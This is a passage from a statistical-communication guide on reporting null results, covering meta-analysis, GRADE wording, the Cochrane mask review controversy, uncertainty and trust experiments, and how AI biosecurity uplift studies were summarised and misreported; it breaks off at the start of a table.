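If the drugs worked and each small trial had a 20% chance of detecting the benefit, about five out of 24 trials would be significant, as they were. If the drugs did nothing, only about one would be significant by luck. Five significant results out of 24 favour a real effect by about 39 to 1, on the simplifying assumption that every trial had the same power. Running more small trials would not have changed the result of the vote, because about four in five of them would also have been non-significant.

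Pooling averages the trials' estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and can detect an effect that a count of significant results would miss. Suppose four equally large trials each find a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 4. Each trial's 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14, which includes zero, so none of the four results is significant. Averaging the four estimates halves the standard error to 2, and the pooled interval runs from about 2 to 10, which excludes zero.

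Doctors could have known much sooner that the clot-dissolving drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992) pooled the trials of one of these drugs, streptokinase, adding them in order of completion. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds of death were 0.74 times as high with the drug (interval 0.59 to 0.92). Researchers went on to run 25 more trials. According to *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995), doctors did not widely recommend the treatment until two very large trials confirmed the benefit in the 1980s.

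In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviewers, McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call vote counting by significance "unacceptable". Treating a significant and a non-significant result as opposing votes also created the false conflict between the two anti-inflammatory drug studies described earlier.

The evidence from two null results can largely cancel out. On the first attempt in the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. That favours a doubling over no difference by about 2.1 to 1. The Active Site trial favours no difference by 2.6 to 1. Likelihood ratios from independent studies can be combined by multiplying them, which here gives about 1.2 to 1 in favour of no difference. Someone who only counted null results would have taken both studies as evidence that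 AI makes no difference. The pilot's final results, four successes against three, favour no difference by 1.1 to 1, but ten people are too few to settle whether a doubling or no difference is right.

### When pooling is unsafe

That multiplication is valid only if "AI doubles success" means the same thing in both studies. It barely does, because the tasks, the models and the amount of human help all differed. Cochrane, the organisation behind the handbook, requires its reviewers to pool studies only if the participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the combined result to be meaningful. RAND's scores for attack plans, OpenAI's scores for written answers and Active Site's laboratory successes are too different to pool, so an average of the three would not describe the effect of any model on any task.

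Missing studies are harder to spot. By 1990, seven small trials seemed to show that magnesium greatly reduced deaths after a heart attack, and in 1993 other researchers called it an "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" treatment. Then a very large trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. Egger and Davey Smith looked for missed trials by searching journals by hand and in other languages. They found five more, but all five also suggested a benefit.

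Egger and Davey Smith then plotted each trial's result against its size. The results of small trials should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and in the streptokinase trials they did. The magnesium trials had a gap where the small unfavourable ones should have been, probably because nobody had published them. The trial researchers may also have handled some of the data badly. In one trial, a significant reduction in deaths from heart disease disappeared when researchers counted all patients in their originally assigned groups. They concluded that readers should distrust any pooled result based only on small trials, however significant it is.

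For uplift studies, even the direction of publication bias is hard to guess. Some studies stay secret. A developer might prefer to publish a reassuring null result, while an academic group might find a dramatic gain easier to publish. Registering every study before it starts would help, as Egger and Davey Smith recommended for medicine.

Pooling also can't repair studies that were unable to show an effect. Likelihood ratios for different outcomes in one trial should not be multiplied as if they were independent, because they come from the same people. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) opens with the heading "Do not start here!" and recommends prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. A prediction interval is closer to what an official wants to know about the next model than the average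 effect of earlier ones.

### A null in the laboratory and a large gain on the computer

Researchers from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio published the computer-based study mentioned earlier, in which beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, in February 2026, the same month as the Active Site paper. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, allowed up to 13 hours for the longest problems and offered several leading models from mid-2025. Researchers also use most of the study's eight problem sets to test the models themselves.

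The 4.16 is apparently an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose about three and a half-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On one test of practical virology questions, the average score was 28% with models and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%.

One weakness of this study is that its results rest on few people, though they answered many questions. Ten people without a scientific background did all the work on six of the eight sets, alternating between having models and not having them. For the one set without a gain, Zhang and colleagues had given everybody a key scientific paper, and those without models scored slightly higher, 58% against 53%. The researchers suspect that the models could add little once nobody had to search for the right source. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

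A significant result and a null result do not necessarily conflict, so we have to compare the effects. The odds ratio for Active Site's main outcome was 0.78, with a rough interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which barely overlaps with the computer study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If the true odds ratios were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The two studies probably measured effects that differ, which is a reason not to pool them. A standard weighted average would give an odds ratio of about 3.5, close to the computer study's result because that study was more precise. That average would be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory.

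*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both papers, points out that the computer tasks tested knowledge, reasoning and planning, at which the models are already very good, while the laboratory work also required manual skill and familiarity with equipment. That probably explains most of the difference between the results, but it doesn't fit all the details. In the Active Site trial, the clearest sign that the models helped was in keeping cells alive, a very hands-on task. They helped least with assembling DNA, although the first steps of that task were done on a computer.

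How people used the models may also be part of the explanation. In the computer study, a useful answer could earn a point immediately, while in the laboratory one wrong choice could undo weeks of work, and only people who completed all three core tasks counted as successful. When hardly anyone completes all three, several modest improvements can leave the number who do almost unchanged.

An official should therefore update two beliefs separately. The computer study is strong evidence that models from mid-2025 helped beginners answer hard biology questions, while the laboratory trial is only weak evidence against models doubling beginners' success at laboratory work. Neither tested a beginner who plans the work with a model and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The commentary describes this as the next important experiment. The computer study might be the better guide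 to how such a beginner would do.

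## Wording the finding and showing its range

Someone who has worked out what conclusion a null result supports still has to put it into a sentence, and many decision-makers will read only that sentence. Medical reviewers have tried to standardise such sentences, and in 2023 one of their standard phrases set off a public dispute about face masks.

### The GRADE statements

Reviewers use GRADE to rate their certainty in an estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if the estimate is imprecise, but also if the trials were badly run, had inconsistent results or tested the wrong people or outcomes, or if researchers may have left unfavourable trials unpublished. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) provides sentences for each combination of certainty and size of effect, and Cochrane's handbook recommends the same wording.

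A reviewer first chooses the level of certainty, then decides whether the effect is large, moderate, small but important, or too small to matter. The table shows some of the wordings for a hypothetical drug that might prevent relapses.

| Certainty | Estimate close to no effect | Estimate of a large reduction |
|---|---|---|
| High | The drug results in little to no difference in relapses | The drug results in a large reduction in relapses |
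| Moderate | The drug probably results in little to no difference in relapses | The drug probably results in a large reduction in relapses |
| Low | The drug may result in little to no difference in relapses | The drug may result in a large reduction in relapses |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on relapses | The same sentence |

These sentences are better than "no significant difference" because they show how large the effect seems to be and how far to trust that estimate.

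Santesso and colleagues tested draft wordings in a survey of 110 people and analysed the answers of the 91 who had not worked on the project. One example was a treatment with 2 more hip fractures per 1,000 people and an interval from 2 fewer to 6 more. Twenty percent of respondents rejected "little to no difference", and between 35% and 40% rejected "does not reduce". For low-certainty evidence, half rejected "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural. But 72% of respondents were specialists in the methods of reviews or guidelines, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. The survey asked which wordings people accepted, so it is weak evidence of what a minister would understand by them.

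Under GRADE, the words for the size of an effect depend only on the estimate, and the width of the interval affects only the certainty. Santesso and colleagues give two examples on a ten-point quality-of-life scale, where a change of 1 point is important and the certainty is low. For an estimated gain of 1.5 points (interval −1.2 to 4.2), the reviewer writes that the treatment "may increase quality of life". For an estimated gain of 0.3 points (interval −1.8 to 2.3), the treatment "may have little to no effect". Both results are inconclusive nulls because both intervals include an important gain and an important loss, yet the first wording sounds promising and the second sounds like a reason to give up on the treatment.

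Santesso and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that a confidence interval reflects only chance. It does not widen when a trial was badly run or when unfavourable trials are missing, whereas a certainty rating can take all of this into account. That is a good reason not to rely on the interval alone, but the interval is still needed because an official who reads only "may have little to no effect" cannot tell that a gain of 2 points, twice the important amount, is still possible. The guidance also allows reviewers to report the estimate, the interval and the certainty rating together, which is safer for a null result.

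### The 2023 mask review

The Cochrane review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) covers 78 randomised trials. The table shows three of its results, none statistically significant.

| Comparison | Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators with surgical masks | Respiratory illness | 0.70 (0.45 to 1.10) | Very low | "very uncertain" |
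| N95 respirators with surgical masks | Flu-like illness | 0.82 (0.66 to 1.03) | Low | "may be effective" |
| Surgical masks with no masks, in the community | Laboratory-confirmed flu or COVID-19 | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) | Moderate | "probably makes little or no difference" |

The last result, from six trials with 13,919 participants, became famous. The Scientific American opinion column *What Went Wrong with a Highly Publicized COVID Mask Analysis?* listed headlines including "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing" and "Masks Still Don't Work". NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, reported that the review had found masking "not beneficial", although it mentioned the reviewers' cautions. Tom Jefferson, the review's lead author, told an interviewer that masks made no difference.

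In Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023), Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called "masks don't work" an inaccurate and misleading interpretation of the review and described the results as inconclusive. She added that the trials had tested programmes to promote masks, so they could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3% of people in the promotion group wore masks, compared with 13.3% in the other group.

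Suppose a mask cuts the wearer's own risk by 30% and protects nobody else. With those rates of mask-wearing, the promotion group would have only about 9% fewer infections than the other group. An interval from 28% fewer infections to 42% more cannot distinguish that reduction from no effect.

The physician Vinay Prasad and a co-author objected that Soares-Weiser had singled out one review for following normal practice. They collected 20 consecutive Cochrane reviews in which a main result had moderate or high certainty and an interval that included the possibility of no effect. In 19, the reviewers wrote that the treatment made no difference, had no effect, or something similar. (Prasad later wrote in the post *Update on Cochrane Review of Masks* that other reviewers had "always" read such results as negative, which slightly overstates the count.) In June 2024, Cochrane dropped its request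 for changes to the abstract and plain-language summary.

Soares-Weiser was right about the headlines, because the interval includes a worthwhile benefit and the trials tested encouragement to wear masks. But she called the result "inconclusive" when the reviewers had rated it as moderately certain. A journalist who wrote "probably makes little or no difference" was quoting the review correctly.

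Prasad was right that Jefferson and colleagues had used Cochrane's standard wording, and that it was unfair to treat this as their mistake alone. But his count shows that the wording is common, not that it is accurate. Hemming and colleagues found a similar habit in more than half of the trial abstracts they examined. Prasad also grouped "probably makes little or no difference" with a flat "no effect". One of his 20 results, for a radiotherapy treatment, was a hazard ratio of 0.83 with an interval from 0.66 to 1.04. Under GRADE's rule, an estimate that far from 1 should not be described in the same words as 1.01 just because neither is significant.

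The moderate rating seems to be the weakest point. Jefferson and colleagues judged that most of the trials had a high or unclear risk of bias, and the interval was wide. A low rating would have changed "probably" to "may". Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks...*, added to the confusion. Its key message was "We are uncertain", but it stated further down that masks "may make little to no difference" to flu-like illness and "probably" make little or no difference to confirmed infections. The abstract used "probably" for both. People on either side could therefore quote Cochrane accurately.

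"Little" is also a judgement about what matters. In a PLOS blog post, *What a New Review Reveals About the Mask Effectiveness Debate*, Hilda Bastian, a Cochrane founder, compared the review with a later one led by Trish Greenhalgh. For flu-like illness, Jefferson's team had a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) and Greenhalgh's had 0.89 (0.87 to 0.91). The teams included different trials and calculated some results differently. Bastian suspects that one trial Jefferson's team left out accounts for much of the difference. But Greenhalgh's pooled figure is identical to her team's figure for a single trial, so that trial probably dominates it. Bastian thinks an 11% reduction could make a real difference to public health over time. Someone else might call it little, and a reader cannot tell which view the reviewers took unless they give a threshold.

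A better sentence about the confirmed infections would have been: "Encouraging people to wear masks may have cut infections by up to 28% or raised them by up to 42%, and these trials cannot show how well masks protect people who wear them consistently." It is longer than "little or no difference", but much harder to misrepresent as "masks don't work".

### "There is no evidence that"

In another interview, Jefferson said of masks, "There is just no evidence that they make any difference. Full stop." Soares-Weiser said this misrepresented the review, while Prasad and his co-author thought it was consistent with the review's conclusion.

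They could disagree like this because "no evidence" has two meanings. It can mean that nobody has shown that masks work, which the pooled trials roughly support, or that careful research has shown that they don't, which the trials do not support. Most listeners will hear the second meaning, especially with "full stop" at the end. Even the first meaning is a little too strong, because a study can provide weak evidence for an effect without proving it.

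The Scientific American column describes a similar confusion over dental floss. In 2016, news reports dismissed flossing as a waste of time, and *Newsweek* announced that the "flossing myth" had "been shattered". Dentists replied that they could see the difference in their patients' teeth and gums. Those observations aren't strong evidence, since people who floss may also brush better. But the lack of good trials meant that nobody had measured the benefit well, not that there was none.

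In a blog post for Cochrane UK, Martin Burton describes an invented trial of a drug for seeing in the dark. One of the 20 people given the drug can see in the dark, as can one of the 20 not given it. Burton warns against "the treatment did not work" and recommends "we did not find any evidence that the treatment worked". The recommended wording is accurate, and a statistician would understand it. But a minister might not notice the difference, and neither sentence shows how little the trial could establish. By Newcombe's method, the data are compatible with anything from 19 fewer people in every hundred seeing in the dark with the drug to 19 more.

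It is usually better to drop the phrase and describe what researchers have done:

- **If there are no studies:** "Nobody has tested whether this model helps beginners."
- **If the studies are weak:** "Ten people have tried it, which is too few to tell whether the model helps."
- **If the studies are strong:** "Trials with 4,000 people rule out an increase of more than 3 successes per hundred."

A newspaper could report all three as "there is no evidence that the model helps", but an official might respond to the first by commissioning a study and to the third by dropping the question.

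### "Compatibility intervals"

Amrhein and colleagues, who proposed retiring statistical significance, also suggested renaming confidence intervals "compatibility intervals" because they thought "confidence" encourages people to trust an interval too much. Effects just outside the interval are only slightly less compatible with the data than those just inside, and effects near the middle are more compatible than those near the ends.

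Imbens (2021), in *Statistical significance, p values and the reporting of uncertainty*, is less worried about over-reading. He argues that intervals often serve policymakers better than significance does, that Bayesian intervals would be better still, and that people can in many cases interpret a confidence interval as a Bayesian one. On this view, an official who thinks the true effect is 95% likely to lie in the interval is technically wrong, but the mistake often does little harm. It does more harm when there was good reason beforehand to expect a particular effect. For example, the Active Site interval includes both AI cutting beginners' success by three-quarters and AI raising it slightly, but few people would have thought the two equally likely.

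"Compatibility interval" is a more accurate name than "confidence interval", but a reader new to it may need just as much explanation. A briefing can avoid both terms by putting the idea in an ordinary sentence, such as "The results are compatible with anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10." The technical name can go in a note for readers who want to check the calculation.

### Counts and both ends of the range

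In their abstract, Jefferson and colleagues explained the hand-washing result better than the mask results. They converted the hand-washing risk ratio of 0.86 into numbers of people. Of every 1,000 people, 380 would have a respiratory infection without a hand-washing programme and 327 would have one with it, with a range from 308 to 342. For masks, the abstract gives only ratios. If 100 people in every 1,000 would have a confirmed infection without masks, the mask result would correspond to 101 with them, with a range from 72 to 142. Stated this way, the range clearly includes effects large enough to matter.

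Counts also help writers choose a word for the size of an effect. Santesso and colleagues point out that a treatment with a risk ratio of 0.84 prevents about 3 hip fractures per 1,000 people if 20 would otherwise have one, but 32 if 200 would. Most people would call the first effect small, while many would call the second moderate or large.

Counts are easier to follow when they all use the same denominator, because readers have to do arithmetic to compare "1 in 14" with "1 in 19". Counts out of 100 suit most trials, and counts out of 1,000 suit rare outcomes. It also helps to give the rate without the treatment first, and to state both ends of the range in the same form so that "may lower" is as prominent as "may raise".

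In the Active Site trial, about 7 beginners in 100 succeeded without AI, and the interval for the difference with AI ran from 10 fewer to 7 more. If a briefing puts these figures side by side, they seem to allow for minus three successes. The rougher range of success rates calculated earlier is clearer: "Without AI, about 7 beginners in 100 finished. With AI, the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 17."

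### Charts that show the smallest effect that matters

A chart of a null result should usually show the difference between the groups, not a separate bar for each group. Readers tend to conclude from overlapping intervals that there is no difference, and this can be wrong. Suppose two groups average 10 and 13 points, each with a standard error of 1. Their 95% intervals, from 8 to 12 and from 11 to 15, overlap. But the difference is 3 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero.

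The chart below shows the Active Site trial and the two invented trials from the start. The scale is the change in successes per hundred people. Each "o" marks an estimate, and the vertical lines mark 0 (no effect) and 5 (the smallest effect that matters).

```
                             0    5
Small trial   ---------------|----|----o------------------------
Large trial                --|o-- |
Active Site        ---------o|----|--
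```

All three intervals cross the line at zero, so all three results are non-significant. Only the large trial's interval stops short of the line at 5. An official can see which null result is informative without knowing what a P value is, provided that someone chose the threshold of 5 in advance and for a good reason. If officials disagree about the threshold, the chart can have two lines.

Charts with intervals can mislead too. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked online workers to imagine competing to slide a boulder across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". The workers could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

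Some participants saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the two averages. With 1,000 slides of each boulder, these intervals were only about 2 metres wide and did not overlap. Others saw prediction intervals, which show where 95% of individual slides would land. For the standard boulder, that was about 70 to 130 metres. Among the 1,743 people who passed an attention check, those who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those who saw prediction intervals guessed 67%. The first group offered to pay 80 Ice Dollars for it and the second offered 50, when a fair price would have been 17.5.

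People had mistaken a precise average for a predictable outcome. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption only narrowed the gap. In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues kept the confidence intervals and stretched the axis to cover the full range of slides. This helped somewhat, but prediction intervals and animations of individual slides worked better. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that experts made the same mistake. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) report in *Putting scientific results in perspective* that adding confidence intervals to a difference in averages can make readers overestimate a treatment even more.

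None of this is a reason to drop confidence intervals from a briefing on a null result. Hofman and colleagues tested people deciding for themselves, and note that a policymaker may care more about the average over a large group. Their experiments also used nonzero effects, so they do not show how people read a chart of a null result. But readers seem likely to make a similar mistake, taking a narrow interval around zero to mean that a treatment does nothing for anybody, when it may help some people and harm others. A caption such as "Average effect across all beginners; individuals may differ" takes little space and could prevent this misreading.

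The caption should also define the error bars. Hofman and colleagues cite a survey of error bars in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% showed standard errors, 42% standard deviations and only one bar a 95% confidence interval. A bar of one standard error is about half as long as a 95% interval, so a reader who mistakes it for one will think an inconclusive null is about twice as precise as it is.

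### Whether stating the range costs trust

Press officers and advisers may leave out a range because they fear that including one will make the source look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

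In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.03, which was not significant, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.21. People's views on immigration did not noticeably change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures.

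The BBC experiment tested the case closest to a null result. Readers learned that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some also saw a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range included the earlier figure, so the reported rise was in doubt. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but van der Bles and colleagues found no significant fall in trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Adding only the word "estimated" did not significantly change how certain the figure seemed, and it had no detectable effect in an online experiment either, so "an estimated 3.9%" is no substitute for a range.

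Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague statement lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. This null result is informative because the interval, from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 0.01, excludes any fall that most press officers would worry about. Kerr and colleagues advise against replacing a known range with "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

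Other research has found mixed effects on trust. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which ranges made a source seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of participants, but dishonest or incompetent to between 8% and 20%. In an experiment described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, students who read news articles about cancer research trusted scientists more when the scientists acknowledged the limitations of their own work. Kerr and colleagues never found that communicating uncertainty raised trust, so an adviser can't count on a range to do so, but any loss of trust usually seems to be small.

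Lower trust in the number isn't always bad, either. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to rely less on a figure after learning that it is uncertain. Advisers should worry more that people may notice a range without noticing how wide it is. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". This had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, although with a P value of 0.055, a modest effect remains possible. The result fits Vivalt and Coville's finding that people give too little weight to precision. A briefing should therefore explain what each end of the range would mean for the decision.

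These experiments compared ways of describing uncertainty about a statistic. None tested what people would do next if the same null result were described as "no significant difference", as "probably little or no difference", or as a range. Testing this with officials would be the best check on the advice here.

### Sentences to use and to avoid

The examples in the table are the large invented trial, two results from the Active Site trial, and the maths exam on which every pupil got full marks. A result leans towards an effect when its interval includes zero but lies mostly on one side of it. Such a result is usually also inconclusive, but calling it "inconclusive" without giving the estimate would hide its direction.

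| Type of result | Use | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Informative null | "With the model, between 2 fewer and 3 more people in every hundred would succeed. An increase of 5 would have changed our decision." | "The trial proved that the model has no effect." |
| Inconclusive null | "Without AI, about 7 beginners in 100 finished. With AI, it could be anywhere from 2 to 17, so we cannot tell whether AI doubles their chances." | "There is no evidence that AI helps beginners." |
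| Leaning towards an effect | "Our best estimate is that AI helped 14 more beginners in every hundred keep cells alive, but the range runs from 2 fewer to 28 more." | "AI made no significant difference to keeping cells alive." |
| Test too insensitive | "Every pupil got full marks, so this exam could not show whether the new course helped." | "Pupils learned no more from the new course than from the old one." |

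## Writing the briefing and following how it is retold

A briefing on a null result usually needs versions of several lengths. A minister may read one line on a list, then a paragraph in a folder, and then ask questions aloud. The versions have to agree, because the minister will probably remember the simplest one.

The example here is the Active Site trial. Suppose a minister must decide whether to keep a rule requiring developers to put safeguards on their models' answers about dangerous biology. Suppose also that, before the results came out, officials agreed that a doubling of beginners' success would be reason enough to keep the rule. By that standard, the result is an inconclusive null.

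### One sentence

> A 2025 laboratory trial could not show whether AI doubles beginners' chances of success, because too few of them finished. About 7 in 100 succeeded without AI, and with it the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 17 in 100.

The sentence opens with what the trial could not settle, so a reader who stops halfway still has the right conclusion. It gives the year because the models have changed since. It leaves out the observed rate with AI, 5 in 100, because "seven without AI, five with it" is accurate but would lead many readers to conclude that AI made people worse.

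### One paragraph

> In summer 2025, a research non-profit gave 153 beginners eight weeks for three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models. Without AI, five of 76 people finished (about 7 in 100), and with AI, four of 77 did. With so few finishers, the true figure with AI could be from 2 to 17 in 100, so we cannot tell whether AI doubles a beginner's chances, the increase we agreed would matter. People with AI did better on most tasks, possibly by luck. The trial did not test trained biologists or newer models. We recommend keeping the safeguards, because we think missing a real doubling would do more harm than keeping safeguards we don't need. We will review this by 30 June 2027.

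The raw counts are now safe to include, because the next sentence explains how little readers can conclude from them. "Possibly by luck" replaces several P values, which can go in a note with the names of the models. "We recommend" and "we think" separate the officials' judgement from the finding, so a minister who disagrees about the costs can reject the advice without disputing the trial.

### Five likely questions

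| Question | Spoken answer |
|---|---|
| "So is it safe?" | "This trial can't tell us. It looked at whether AI helps beginners with one kind of laboratory work, and too few people finished to say. It didn't look at trained biologists, or at getting hold of materials." |
| "Did it work or not?" | "We don't know whether AI helped people finish. The best sign of help was in keeping cells alive, which 69 in 100 managed with AI and 55 without. Even that gap might be luck." |
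| "Why not run a bigger study?" | "It's worth doing, but it would take about 900 people to be fairly sure of ruling out a doubling. The last one had 153, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year." |
| "Does this hold for today's models?" | "We shouldn't assume so. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones no longer make some of the same mistakes. They might help beginners more, but this trial can't show how much." |
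| "What should I do now?" | "Keep the safeguards until the June review, and support a larger trial. If it rules out a doubling, I'd advise you to look at the rule again." |

If a decision-maker asks "So is it safe?" and an adviser replies "there's no sign of danger," the adviser will seem to have said yes. The trial tested something much narrower. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so no participant had to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

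A yes or no answer to "Did it work or not?" may cover the wrong outcome. The researchers wrote in their discussion that access to models "did not improve" completion of the core sequence but "did improve" performance with cells. The second claim has some support, since people with AI reached that stage significantly sooner. But the wording makes both findings sound equally settled, when the trial could provide very little evidence about completion of the core sequence.

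The 900 people in the third answer come from a new calculation, because ruling out a doubling takes more people than detecting one, which needed about 250 per group. If the models were useless, a trial would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance that its 95% interval ended below a ratio of 2. Longer trials or more achievable tasks would also help, by producing more successes. Cost is a fairly weak excuse. METR puts the trial's $1.9 million between the estimated costs of two well-known sets of biology test questions, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It adds that letting participants use one more model is straightforward once they have been recruited.

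How much today's AI models help evidently depends on the exact task, even when the task needs no manual skill. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners averaged 0.78 with models and 0.17 without on a coding exercise about DNA fragments. In the Active Site trial, models of about the same age often led people to the wrong pieces of DNA. An adviser who says that AI can supply knowledge but not skilled hands, and that newer models therefore won't matter much, would be oversimplifying.

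The briefing needs to answer "What should I do now?" with a recommendation, even though the result is inconclusive. METR's account supports preparing early. Safeguards take months to build, and using them before they are urgently needed lets developers find out how often they block legitimate science. A minister can accept this argument about timing without believing that the models are dangerous.

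### How others summarised the trial

The trial's researchers give the dates, both completion rates and the P value in their abstract, and conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". "Substantially" sounds as if the trial had measured an upper limit on the increase. The only interval in the abstract, 0.74 to 2.62, comes from the pooled model and describes a typical task. The interval for completion itself, 0.24 to 2.62, appears only in the results, and the admission that the trial was "underpowered" comes near the end of the discussion. A reader of the abstract could easily miss that a doubling of completion was still possible.

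Active Site was more candid in its own post. It called the confidence intervals "wide" and explained that estimating the effect precisely would take a larger sample. But it also wrote that the data gave "some confidence there was not a large effect", without saying how big an effect would count as large. The statement is right if "large" means 15 extra successes per hundred, but wrong for the minister in this example, who would call a doubling large.

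A forum post responding to the trial had a title stating flatly that the models hadn't helped novices build viruses. The text was much better, giving both completion rates, the P value and the pooled estimate with its range, though not the interval for the main result. The writer also worried that people would mistake "not much novice uplift" for "not much risk". Anyone who saw only the title would have missed all of this.

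The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the trial accurately in one sentence. It reports that access to the models "did not significantly improve" novices' ability to complete the tasks, with modest gains in intermediate progress. The sentence gives the number of participants and the age of the models, but leaves out the completion rates, the interval and the trial's low statistical power.

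The review's abstract goes further and states that laboratory studies "find that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers". This turns the null result into a finding about what caused it, which the trial was not designed to test. The beginners' unexpected success with cells and the models' wrong advice on DNA both cast some doubt on that explanation. The review does also cite a paper that disputes the importance of tacit knowledge, and it warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study.

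Retellings can also overstate an effect. The Quantum Zeitgeist headline *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* gives the success rate with AI on the most favourable core task but omits the 55% success rate without it. The article's opening paragraph does mention the lack of a significant overall improvement.

### How RAND's result became "no effect"

The wording of RAND's null result changed within about a week of its release in January 2024. Mouton and colleagues reported the lack of a statistically significant difference in their first key finding, but only after a much stronger claim about the models' "capability frontier". Several pages later, they explained why the exercise might have missed a real effect.

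RAND's own newsletter item about the study, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (25 January 2024), left out the statistics. It said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" and concluded that today's models "do not increase the operational risk". It mentioned that more research would be important as the technology evolved, but not the number of teams or any uncertainty about the result.

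DailyAI, a news site, reported the RAND study but gave its title as "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". The report has a different title, so this was probably the headline of RAND's press release. DailyAI quoted the finding of no statistically significant difference, then restated it, "in other words", as meaning that ChatGPT would tell people nothing they couldn't already find on Google. DailyAI acknowledged in the same article that RAND had not named the models it tested.

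On the day of the newsletter, a post titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (2024) appeared on the forum LessWrong. Whoever chose this title meant it to correct an earlier one, which had announced what RAND "doesn't believe" and seemed to presume too much about a large organisation. The next day, Lizka (2024) reused the newer title on another forum and acknowledged borrowing it.

The following week, a post about OpenAI's study said in its title that OpenAI "also" found no effect. It opened by saying RAND's report indicated that models have no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons. RAND had scored written plans, and nobody had tried to make anything. OpenAI's own write-up also changed the outcome RAND had measured, saying Mouton and colleagues concluded that models "do not increase information access at this time".

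Most of this was not the forums' fault. The first title, "No effect on viability", was a misreading of a null result, but it was a narrower claim than the one in RAND's newsletter. Walsh wrote two months later that RAND's stated conclusion might itself be an overstatement, because the study had dealt only with planning.

The newsletter's phrase "today's LLMs" also caused a problem, because someone reading it in a copy may not know which date it refers to. By the end of 2025, RAND had published the paper by Brent and McKelvey, whose title states that contemporary models increase the risk. They warned that flawed safety assessments could create "a false sense of security". An official with both documents might think RAND had contradicted itself, though the documents concerned different models.

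### How OpenAI's result became "a slight risk"

OpenAI introduced its GPT-4 study by saying that the model provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" describes an upper limit, but the experts' average gain was only an estimate, and the data were compatible with a much larger gain. OpenAI acknowledged further down, in a list of limitations, that the study could detect "only very large effect sizes".

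Journalists repeated the phrase but changed what it referred to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* describes GPT-4 in its first sentence as posing "at most" a slight risk. Anders (2024) used almost the same words in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, written for the news site Semafor. Business Insider and Quartz also covered the study.

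| Where | Wording | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
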